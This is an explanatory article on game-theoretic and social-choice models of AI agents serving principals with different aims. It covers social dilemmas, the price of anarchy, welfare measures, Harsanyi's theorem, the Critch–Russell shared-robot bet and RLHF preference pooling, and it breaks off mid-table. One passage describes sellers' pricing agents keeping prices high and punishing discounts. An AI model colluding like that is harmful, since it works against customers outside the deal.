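# Social-choice and equilibrium models of AI systems with different objectives

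## Games, equilibrium and measures of social welfare

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions, usually on someone's behalf. It might set prices for a shop, pick a route for a passenger, or negotiate the price of a used bicycle. Economists call the person or organisation behind the agent its principal. A single agent with a single principal can be judged by how well it serves that principal. But when several agents act at once for principals who want different things, each agent's result depends on what the others do, and people can disagree about what a good result for the group would be.

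Game theory studies what happens when parties with separate aims each choose for themselves. Social choice theory studies how to combine separate aims into a single decision, for instance by a vote or a formula. Both theories require only that each party can rank the possible outcomes, so the parties need not be human or selfish. A party's utility, or payoff, is a number for how good an outcome is by that party's own aims. Parties have heterogeneous objectives when they rank the outcomes differently. This definition covers two competing hedge funds, and also two charities whose agents compete for the same vaccines, each for its own region.

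### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The most studied example has two players, A and B, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

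*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,535 written scenarios for testing how language models behave towards one another. In one scenario, two rival states have prototype autonomous weapons. If both accept verifiable limits, they keep rough military parity. If only one state builds the weapons, it gains a decisive advantage. If both build them, they pay for an arms race and end up worse off than under mutual limits, though each is less exposed than if only its rival had built them.

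A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A's best response is therefore to defect in either case, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player plays a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both players to defect, and each gets 1.

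Each agent has done the best it could for its principal, yet the two principals together get 2 when they could have got 6. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each party's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for all.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other available outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because it gives each player 1 when mutual cooperation would give each 3. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak requirement that doesn't settle how much each party should get.

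Some games have no equilibrium if each player must make a fixed choice. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so one player always wants to switch. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise, and in matching pennies each player tosses a fair coin. Other games have several equilibria with very different payoffs, so knowing that agents reached an equilibrium is not enough to tell how well they did. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through an example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward). Two players want to meet but prefer different venues. Meeting at either venue is an equilibrium that gives one player 2 and the other 1. In a third equilibrium, both players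 randomise, miss each other five times in nine, and average two thirds each.

The same monograph cautions against reading an equilibrium as a forecast. At an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its strategy, but no general result guarantees that agents learning separately, each from its own payoffs, will reach one.

Cobben and colleagues had 15 language models play their scenarios, each against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average, with a range from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time on average. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are of little use for judging current systems. The effect of the story is harder to dismiss, because the behaviour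 changed while the strategic structure stayed the same. A table of payoffs alone may therefore be a poor guide to what a language model will do.

### Cooperation by repetition

The argument for defection assumes that the players play only once. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly and remember what happened in earlier rounds. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can represent the players' patience or the probability that there will be another round.

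Now let both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Game theorists call this the grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good when $3 \geq 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, and that works out to

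$$\delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from that defection and the payoff in each later round. Cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67 at $\delta = 0.4$, but at $\delta = 0.6$ cooperation is worth more, 7.5 against 6.5. The payoffs of a single round are the same in both cases, and no outside authority enforces cooperation.

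The result fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Milder punishments also require more patient players to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other player's previous move, punishes a defection for only one round, so a player can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating. With these payoffs, alternating gives a higher payoff than always cooperating when $\delta$ is below 2/3. If the players see each other's moves only through a noisy signal, any rule that punishes defection will sometimes punish a partner who cooperated.

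A deeper problem is that repetition allows far too many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain practically any division of payoffs that the game can produce on average, as long as each player gets more than the 1 it can secure by always defecting. Both players could average 3 per round, or one could average 4.3 and the other 1.01, and in either case neither would gain by deviating.

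Garrido-Merchán concludes that if an experiment with AI agents finds defection at $\delta = 0.4$ and cooperation at $\delta = 0.6$, the result reflects the threshold of 1/2 and provides no information about the learning algorithm. Similarly, an agent with no record of earlier rounds cannot punish other players, so in this game it can sustain only mutual defection, however it learns.

### Externalities and the price of anarchy

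In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described a different kind of loss, using an example with two roads. A thousand drivers want to get from one town to another. The wide road takes 1 minute however many people use it. The narrow road takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers are on it, so it takes almost no time when nearly empty and a full minute when everyone uses it.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one. Everyone takes it, everyone spends 1 minute, and the total delay is 1,000 minutes. (The last driver is in fact indifferent between the roads. A second equilibrium with 999 drivers on the narrow road has a total of 999.001 minutes, a difference that can be ignored.)

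If instead 500 drivers took each road, those on the narrow road would need half a minute and those on the wide road a minute, for a total of 250 + 500 = 750 minutes. Nobody would be worse off than before, and half the drivers would be better off. But this arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any driver on the wide road could switch to the narrow one and arrive in 0.501 minutes.

The cause is an externality, which is a harm or benefit that a choice brings to someone who had no part in it and that the chooser does not count. Each additional car on the narrow road slows every other car there by a thousandth of a minute. With 500 cars on the road, an additional driver spends about half a minute and adds about half a minute in total to the other drivers' trips. The total is 1 minute, the same as on the wide road, which is why the even split is best. With a thousand cars, the total is close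 to 2 minutes, but each driver counts only their own minute.

The price of anarchy measures such losses by dividing the group's cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost a planner could arrange. For the two roads it is 1000/750, or 4/3. When payoffs are benefits rather than costs, the best outcome goes in the numerator instead, so the ratio for the prisoner's dilemma is 6/2 = 3.

If delay rises in proportion to traffic, possibly on top of a fixed travel time, the worst possible ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time is 4/3 for any road network with very many small drivers. This limit depends on delay rising so gradually. Suppose instead that the narrow road takes $(x/1000)^{10}$ minutes, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it and spends a minute, for a total of 1,000 minutes, but a planner who sent about 787 drivers there and the rest by the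 wide road would reduce the total to about 285 minutes. The ratio is now around 3.5, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

These bounds are particularly useful for AI systems because some of them cover more than equilibria. Garrido-Merchán points out that where a certain method of proof applies, as it does for Pigou's roads, the bound also holds for the average result of agents that learn by trial and error. The agents' behavior need not settle down, but over time each agent must do about as well as it would have done with its best single fixed action.

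However, the ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes neither the players' reasoning nor the equilibrium, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, about 1.18. The ratio is therefore meaningful only when zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for minutes of delay but usually not for utility.

### Coordination failure and the price of stability

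In the prisoner's dilemma, the good outcome is unstable. A group can also end up in a bad outcome even when a better one is stable. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

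If B hunts stag, A does best to join in (4 against 3). If B hunts hare, A does best to hunt hare too (3 against 1). Hunting stag together and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But doubt about each other can keep them from it. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability $p$ expects $4p + (1-p)$ from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so hunting stag is worthwhile only when $p$ is at least 2/3. If each hunter is only 60% sure of the other, coordination fails and both hunt hare, even though both would rather cooperate.

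The price of stability compares the best possible outcome with the best equilibrium, while the price of anarchy compares it with the worst equilibrium.

| | Best total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Pigou's roads | 750 min | 1,000 min | about 1,000 min | 4/3 | about 4/3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4/3 | 1 |

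Pigou's roads and the stag hunt have the same price of anarchy but need different remedies. Because the stag hunt's price of stability is 1, the hunters need only a reason to trust each other, such as a promise, a custom or a conversation beforehand. A promise does not help on the roads, because a driver still gains by breaking it. Either the payoffs have to change, for example through a tax or a contract, or the drivers have to interact repeatedly.

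Machines often fail to coordinate, even when their aims do not conflict. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two learning agents share the same payoff. Each has three actions, and the pair earns 10, 6 or 4 if both pick the first, the second or the third. They lose 20 if one picks the first and the other picks the second, and any other mismatch earns 0. Early in training, each agent's partner still tries actions at random, so the first action earns −3.33 on average, the second −4.67 and the third +1.33. Both agents learn to play the third and keep earning 4, although they could earn 10. In the stag hunt, too, agents that learn separately and make occasional random errors tend to settle on hunting hare. The language models that Cobben and colleagues tested reached the best joint outcome in 57% of stag hunts, not much better than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though neither player in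 a stag hunt can gain by deviating from that outcome.

### Three measures of social welfare

So far "best for the group" has meant the highest total. That is a choice, and there are others. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for the group. Three are in common use, written here for parties with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum, $u_1 + \dots + u_n$.
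- Egalitarian welfare, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lowest utility, $\min(u_1, \dots, u_n)$.
- Nash welfare is the product of gains, $(u_1 - d_1) \times \dots \times (u_n - d_n)$, where $d_i$ is the fallback: what party $i$ gets if there is no agreement.

Suppose two parties must settle on one of three outcomes, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Outcome | Sum | Product | Minimum |
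|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| (7, 4) | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Each measure ranks a different outcome highest, and all three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality can't decide between them. The sum doesn't depend on how the total is divided. The minimum depends only on the worst-off party, so maximizing it means rejecting any gain to the other party, however large, that would cause the worst-off party even a small loss. The product lies in between, because it tends to rise with the total but falls quickly as any one party's gain approaches zero.

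The product also depends on the fallbacks, so it reflects bargaining power. If the second party has an outside offer worth 2, the products become 0 for (10, 2), 14 for (7, 4) and 15 for (5, 5). The second party's favorite outcome now has the highest product, although the outcomes themselves are the same. This seems right for modeling the deal that two negotiators would strike, but as a standard of fairness it gives more to whoever needed the agreement less.

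In the scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, who take each player's worst payoff as the fallback, the three measures agree 90% of the time, so the researchers report only the sum. But their games are symmetric, with both players facing the same choices and the same stakes. Agents that act for different principals will often be in unequal positions, and disagreements like the one in the table should then be more common.

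### Comparing one party's utility with another's

That table assumes that 5 for one party is the same amount as 5 for the other, which nothing in the definition of utility supports. The numbers summarise one party's own preferences. If a party is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B sits halfway between A and C on its scale. Such choices fix the relative spacing of the outcomes but leave the zero and the size of the unit free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. No choice that a party makes for itself reveals how its unit compares with another party's. The problem is clear with AI agents, because the numbers are often rewards that a developer made up. If one company trains its agent with rewards up to 1 and another with rewards up to 100, it does not follow that the second company's aims matter a hundred times as much.

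Multiplying all of the second party's numbers by ten changes nothing about what that party wants. This is what happens to the three measures:

| Outcome | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 30 | 200 | **10** |
| (7, 40) | 47 | **280** | 7 |
| (5, 50) | **55** | 250 | 5 |

Multiplying the second party's utilities by ten changes the outcome with the highest sum from that party's worst to its best. The outcome with the highest minimum changes in the opposite direction, because the first party now appears worse off. If parties report their own utilities, they can therefore manipulate both measures, by exaggerating under the sum or understating under the minimum. Only the outcome with the highest product stays the same, because every product grows by the same factor of ten.

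Maximizing the product of the parties' utilities often solves this problem in bargaining models, but the product doesn't reflect how much anything matters to anyone. Garrido-Merchán illustrates a related oddity with a pie that two parties divide, each getting nothing if they disagree. One party values its share $x$ at face value. The other is risk-averse and values a share $y$ at $\sqrt{y}$, so the first slices matter to it most. The product $x\sqrt{1-x}$ is highest at $x = 2/3$, so the risk-averse party gets just a third of the pie, simply because it is more easily satisfied.

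A common compromise is to rescale each party's utilities so that the fallback is 0 and the best available outcome is 1, and then add them. In the example this gives 1.4 for (10, 2) and 1.5 for each of the other two outcomes, so the sum no longer separates those two. Rescaling is also an implicit moral judgement, because it gives a party that barely cares the same weight as one with everything at stake. Adding or removing an option at the top of one party's list also changes the result for everyone.

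Economists have tried to settle the matter from first principles, but the difficulty remains. Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which the group's score must be a weighted sum of its members' scores, but it leaves the weights open. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of modest-looking requirements. Payoffs in money or minutes have a common unit, but a minute is still worth more to a passenger with a train to catch than to one who is in no hurry.

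### Whose aims count, and who can choose

Applying these ideas to a particular set of AI agents requires settling two questions. The first is whose aims count. The totals above include only the players, so in Pigou's example they leave out any neighbours who may breathe the drivers' exhaust. Similarly, two sellers' agents that keep prices high and punish each other for any discount are cooperating in the sense of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but whether this counts as good for social welfare depends on whether the total includes their customers.

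The other is whether anyone has the power to choose the outcome. A welfare function ranks outcomes, which is directly useful only to someone who can choose among them, such as the developer of a single machine that serves several people. When each agent answers to its own principal and no one has authority over them all, the outcome depends on what each agent gains by its own moves, and the welfare function can be used only to measure how much the group has lost.

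## One machine that serves two owners with different aims and beliefs

Suppose a couple buys a household robot, or two companies pay for a shared security system. The machine has two owners, called its principals, who may want different things from it. They can settle in advance what it will do by agreeing on a policy, which specifies the machine's action for everything it might observe. The best-known proposal is that the machine should maximize a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

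### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the weighted sum in 1955. He assumed that the owners and the machine each rank risky prospects by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities that might result. He also assumed a unanimity condition. If every owner ranks one prospect at least as high as another, the machine must too, and if some owner also ranks it strictly higher, so must the machine. It follows that the machine ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the owners' utilities.

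Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Here is a compressed version. Put each owner's utility on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let $W(a,b)$ be the machine's score when Alice gets $a$ and Bob gets $b$, with $W(0,0) = 0$. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

- Joint toss: on heads Alice gets $a$ and Bob gets $b$, and on tails both get 0.
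- Split toss: on heads Alice gets $a$ and Bob gets 0, and on tails Alice gets 0 and Bob gets $b$.

Alice has an even chance of $a$ either way, and Bob has an even chance of $b$, so neither cares which toss the machine uses. By unanimity the machine must be indifferent too, which means that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(a,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,b).$$

The score therefore splits into a part for Alice and a part for Bob. Alice is also indifferent between $a$ for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability $a$ and otherwise 0. If Bob gets 0 in both cases, the machine must again be indifferent, so $W(a,0) = a \cdot W(1,0)$. The same holds for Bob, and the result is

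$$W(a,b) = w_A\,a + w_B\,b, \quad \text{where } w_A = W(1,0) \text{ and } w_B = W(0,1).$$

Someone who cares about equality can object to the step with the two tosses. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the joint toss always leaves Alice and Bob equally well off, while the split toss leaves one of them with nothing. Harsanyi's unanimity condition still requires the machine to rank the two tosses equally, because each owner does.

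The theorem does not determine the weights. Alice's weight is the machine's score for an outcome that is best for her and worst for Bob, and the assumptions require only that this outcome be better than the one that is worst for both. The owners have to settle the weights by bargaining or by a moral judgement.

Amartya Sen instead questioned whether the sum measures welfare at all. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose among gambles. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and Alice and Bob are both so cautious that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One outcome gives them well-being of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first has more total well-being (9 against 8), so a utilitarian would choose it, but the second has the higher sum of utilities (4 against 3).

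Weymark had earlier formalized the objection, and in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) he traces it to the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning that its numbers only rank prospects. A utilitarian needs numbers whose sizes are also meaningful. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own, so utilities cannot fail to match it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) also defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism, provided the observer can extend a utilitarian ranking of sure outcomes to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's conditions.

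Two owners negotiating over a robot can mostly ignore this dispute, because they want a Pareto-optimal policy whatever the sum measures. But the theorem applies only if the owners agree on the probabilities, as Alice and Bob do in the proof, where both regard the coin as fair.

### A bet on the color of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what goes wrong when the two owners disagree. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will divide it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. The robot will see the color before it acts.

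| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Always share | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet on the color. Each owner computes $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ and prefers it to sharing.

Suppose instead that the robot maximizes a weighted sum with a fixed weight $r$ on Alice and $1-r$ on Bob. Once it has seen the cake, it compares $30r$ for giving Alice everything, 20 for sharing and $30(1-r)$ for giving Bob everything. To carry out the bet, it must give Alice the whole cake if it is red, which requires $30r \geq 20$, or $r \geq 2/3$. It must also give Bob the whole cake if it is green, which requires $30(1-r) \geq 20$, or $r \leq 1/3$. No fixed weight meets both conditions.

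The fixed weight still fails if the robot breaks ties by color. At $r = 2/3$, the robot is indifferent between giving Alice everything and sharing, so it could let the color decide between those two. But it would never give Bob more than half, so Bob would expect at most 20.

### Weight times probability

The way out is to apply the weights to whole policies, before the robot sees anything. If the owners allow the robot to choose among policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities that they can reach form a convex set, one without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper edge of that set, and at any point on the edge some straight line touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ for which the policy maximizes

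$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B],$$

where $E_A$ is the expectation by Alice's beliefs and $E_B$ the expectation by Bob's. For a machine that makes one observation $o$ and then takes an action $a(o)$, this sum is

$$\sum_o \big[\, w_A\,P_A(o)\,U_A(a(o)) + w_B\,P_B(o)\,U_B(a(o)) \,\big].$$

The action for each cake color appears only in that color's term, so the machine can maximize each term separately. In each term, Alice's utility has the weight $w_A P_A(o)$, which is her starting weight multiplied by the probability she had assigned to the observation $o$. With equal starting weights, her share of the total weight is 0.9 after red and 0.1 after green. The first is above the threshold of 2/3 and the second is below the threshold of 1/3, so the machine carries out the bet.

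Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, first derived the rule for machines that act many times. After observations $o_1, \dots, o_i$, the machine must choose the action that maximizes

$$w_A\,P_A(o_1,\dots,o_i)\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,P_B(o_1,\dots,o_i)\,E_B[U_B].$$

Each owner's probability is the one they assigned to this whole sequence at the start, given the machine's own actions. The expectations now take the observations into account. The machine uses each owner's beliefs to work out what is good for that owner, rather than forming a single view of the world. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights.

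An owner who predicts badly loses influence, and the losses accumulate. Suppose Alice assigned 60% probability to what the robot saw each day, and Bob assigned 50%. If their weights start equal, Alice's is about 6 times Bob's after ten days and about 95 times after 25 days. An owner who assigned zero probability to something that then happens loses all weight permanently. The weights apply to everything the machine does afterwards, so Bob can lose his say in how the robot cleans the house because he made bad predictions about cakes.

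The owners' record on the first cake affects how the robot divides a second one, even if both owners think the two cakes' colors are independent and give the same odds as before. If the first cake was red and the second is green, each owner has been right once, so their weights are equal again and the robot shares the second cake. If the green cake had come first, Bob would have gotten all of it. Each owner expects 27.9 from the second cake under this policy, slightly more than from a fresh bet.

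The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Critch proves the theorem by replacing the two owners with one imaginary owner who is unsure which of two worlds is real. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her aims count, and in the other the same is true of Bob. Evidence for Alice's world is then also a reason to pursue Alice's aims. Taken literally, this is strange, since predicting well doesn't make an owner more deserving, and Critch calls the variable for which world is real a fiction. But the owners can't avoid this pattern without giving up something they both want in advance.

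The owners still have to negotiate the starting weights, which give them only coarse control over the outcome. In the cake example, the robot carries out the same bet for any starting weight on Alice between 0.18 and 0.82. Just above 0.82, it gives Alice all of a red cake and half of a green one, which is worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob. Bob would refuse this if he could get 20 without the robot. A compromise worth 28 to Alice and 22.5 to Bob exists, but the robot has to toss a coin between the two policies before it sees the cake. Critch's list of problems that a usable negotiation method would have to solve includes accounting for what each owner could get without the robot and targeting particular divisions.

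### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet only because their beliefs about the cake conflict. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to endorse the shared preference. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbor. One group dislikes the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring in enough trade and technology to end it. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. An international organization that funded the bridge because everyone wanted it would be relying on reasons that contradict each other.

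*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects $0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$ from the duel and prefers to fight. They can't both be right, because their actual chances of winning add up to 100%.

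The cake has the same structure. If the true probability of red is $p$, the bet is worth $30p$ to Alice and $30(1-p)$ to Bob. The bet is at least as good as sharing for Alice only if $p \geq 2/3$, and for Bob only if $p \leq 1/3$, so no single belief makes it good for both. Whatever the color, the bet produces 30 in total, while sharing would have produced 40. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) counts a deal as an improvement only if everyone wants it and some shared belief would justify it for each of them, a test that the bet on the cake fails. The paper accepts trade that rests on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but trade that rests on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken.

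Mongin describes an impossibility theorem about honoring such agreements. It concerns an observer who has one belief and one utility function, as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer does. If people differ in both beliefs and aims, such an observer can respect all their strict unanimous preferences only by adopting one person's beliefs or one person's utilities. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no such observer can exist. The theorem does not apply to Critch and Russell's machine, because that machine has no single belief.

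Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler still give the machine a single belief but weaken the unanimity condition. The machine must follow a preference the owners share only when they also agree on the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. They prove that the machine's utility function is then a weighted sum of the owners' utilities and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, the machine gives red a probability of 50%. It values the bet at 30 in total and sharing the cake at 40, so it shares the cake.

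Averaging beliefs can also miss what people's private information implies when combined, as an example from Mongin shows. An urn contains black balls and, say, 5% white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew white answers 5%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 5%, the average is 5%, but the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the corresponding criticism of the weaker unanimity condition, which can force a planner to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know.

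A defender of the bet can answer that Mongin's argument concerns an observer who needs reasons of his own, while Alice and Bob are deciding for themselves. If they were offered one robot that shares every cake and another that settles the bet, both would buy the second. This matters to Critch and Russell because they have in mind two nations that will share a powerful AI system only if it attracts both, and that may otherwise race to build separate ones. The answer explains why owners would sign such a contract, but it doesn't show that the contract is good for them. It is least convincing for a machine that runs for years, because one owner may end up with almost no influence. Critch and Russell themselves say the benefit depends on whether the owners are willing to uphold the contract after the machine has settled the bets.

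### What the owners know and what they report

The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. If Alice learned that Bob was sure of green, she might suspect that he had visited the bakery and revise her own estimate before agreeing to anything. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge. The shifting weights are therefore meant for owners who differ in their starting assumptions, but real owners often differ because one has seen something the other has not. Critch suggests that Alice might give up some weight in return for Bob's information, but he leaves the procedure for later work.

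Owners may also misreport their beliefs. Suppose the robot starts from equal weights and relies on the beliefs Alice and Bob report. Bob is 90% sure the cake is green but claims to be undecided. If it is green, his weight is five times Alice's and he gets the whole cake. If it is red, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. This is below the 2 to 1 ratio she needs to get the whole cake, so Bob gets half. By his real beliefs, he now expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29$. Alice can misreport in the same way. The table shows what each expects by their real beliefs, with Alice's figure first.

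| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports 90% red** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both owners claim to be undecided, so the robot shares the cake between them and the gain from the bet disappears. Critch lists getting owners to report their beliefs, utilities and fallbacks honestly as an unsolved part of his program.

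### Owners who discount the future differently

Weights also shift when the owners agree about the facts but differ in patience. Suppose the discount factor $\delta$ from the repeated prisoner's dilemma is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, and their starting weights are equal. After five steps their weights are $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$, so a machine following their original plan gives Alice's payoffs about 19 times the weight of Bob's. Unlike a shift caused by a lost bet, this one is predictable from the start. It also isn't obviously spurious, since impatience is arguably a taste.

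*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that maximizes the sum of its owners' discounted payoffs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate at any time, which costs each of them $1 million that year and brings each $6 million every year after. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table is calculated from the paper's payoff formula and is in millions of dollars.

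| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would. If the work is delayed by a year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, as each sees it in that year. Bob's weighted gain is larger at first, but his weight falls faster than hers, and by the third year her weighted loss is larger. The best plan is to wait two years and then renovate.

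A machine with no memory cannot follow this plan, because the unrenovated hotel looks the same every year and the machine must treat it the same way. It can renovate at once, never renovate, or decide at random each year. Postponing with probability 3/4 each year gives a total of 13.67. (The paper prints the probability as 1/4, but its own payoffs give 13.67 at 3/4.) When all owners share one discount factor, a machine without memory can do as well as any other.

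Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal strategy that uses no randomness and depends only on the current situation and the number of steps so far, so the machine's only memory can be a step count. After a finite number of steps, this strategy does whatever is best for the most patient owner, with ties broken by what is best for the next most patient, and so on. If the discount factors are not too close together, a computer can find the strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the problem is harder if the machine must have no memory. Even with two owners who receive identical payoffs, deciding whether any memoryless strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently.

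The condition on spacing matters because the more patient owner's advantage builds up slowly when the discount factors are nearly equal. In one family of examples, the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead for factors of 10/19 and 11/21, and 120,324 steps ahead for 100/199 and 101/201.

The plan for the hotel also requires the owners to stick to it. After two years Bob is as impatient as before and would again rather postpone the work. If he and Alice make a new plan then, again with equal weights, the best one is to wait another two years. Owners who renegotiate every year therefore never renovate, and they get the 13.50 in the last row.

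## A language model trained on the judgements of people who disagree

Alice and Bob could negotiate over how their robot would weigh their wishes, but the people whose judgements shape a language model usually never meet. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays them to compare the model's answers, pools their choices, and trains the model to give more of the answers they preferred. Pooling makes sense if the raters all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. But if the raters want different things, the pooling method determines whose wishes prevail.

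### From comparisons to a score

Suppose people ask a chatbot which of two parties has the better tax plan. Answer A takes a side, answer B sets out the case for each party, and answer C declines to discuss politics. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A last, because they would rather have no answer than a partisan one.

Each rater sees two answers and picks one. The developer then looks for a score $r(y)$, called a reward, for every answer $y$. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

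$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \quad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. A computer searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In practice, a neural network computes each score from the answer's text, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

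Suppose that every pair comes up equally often and that each answer can have any score. When the scores fit the data best, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the scores rank the answers by average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds when the raters disagree. The average win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule.

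| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
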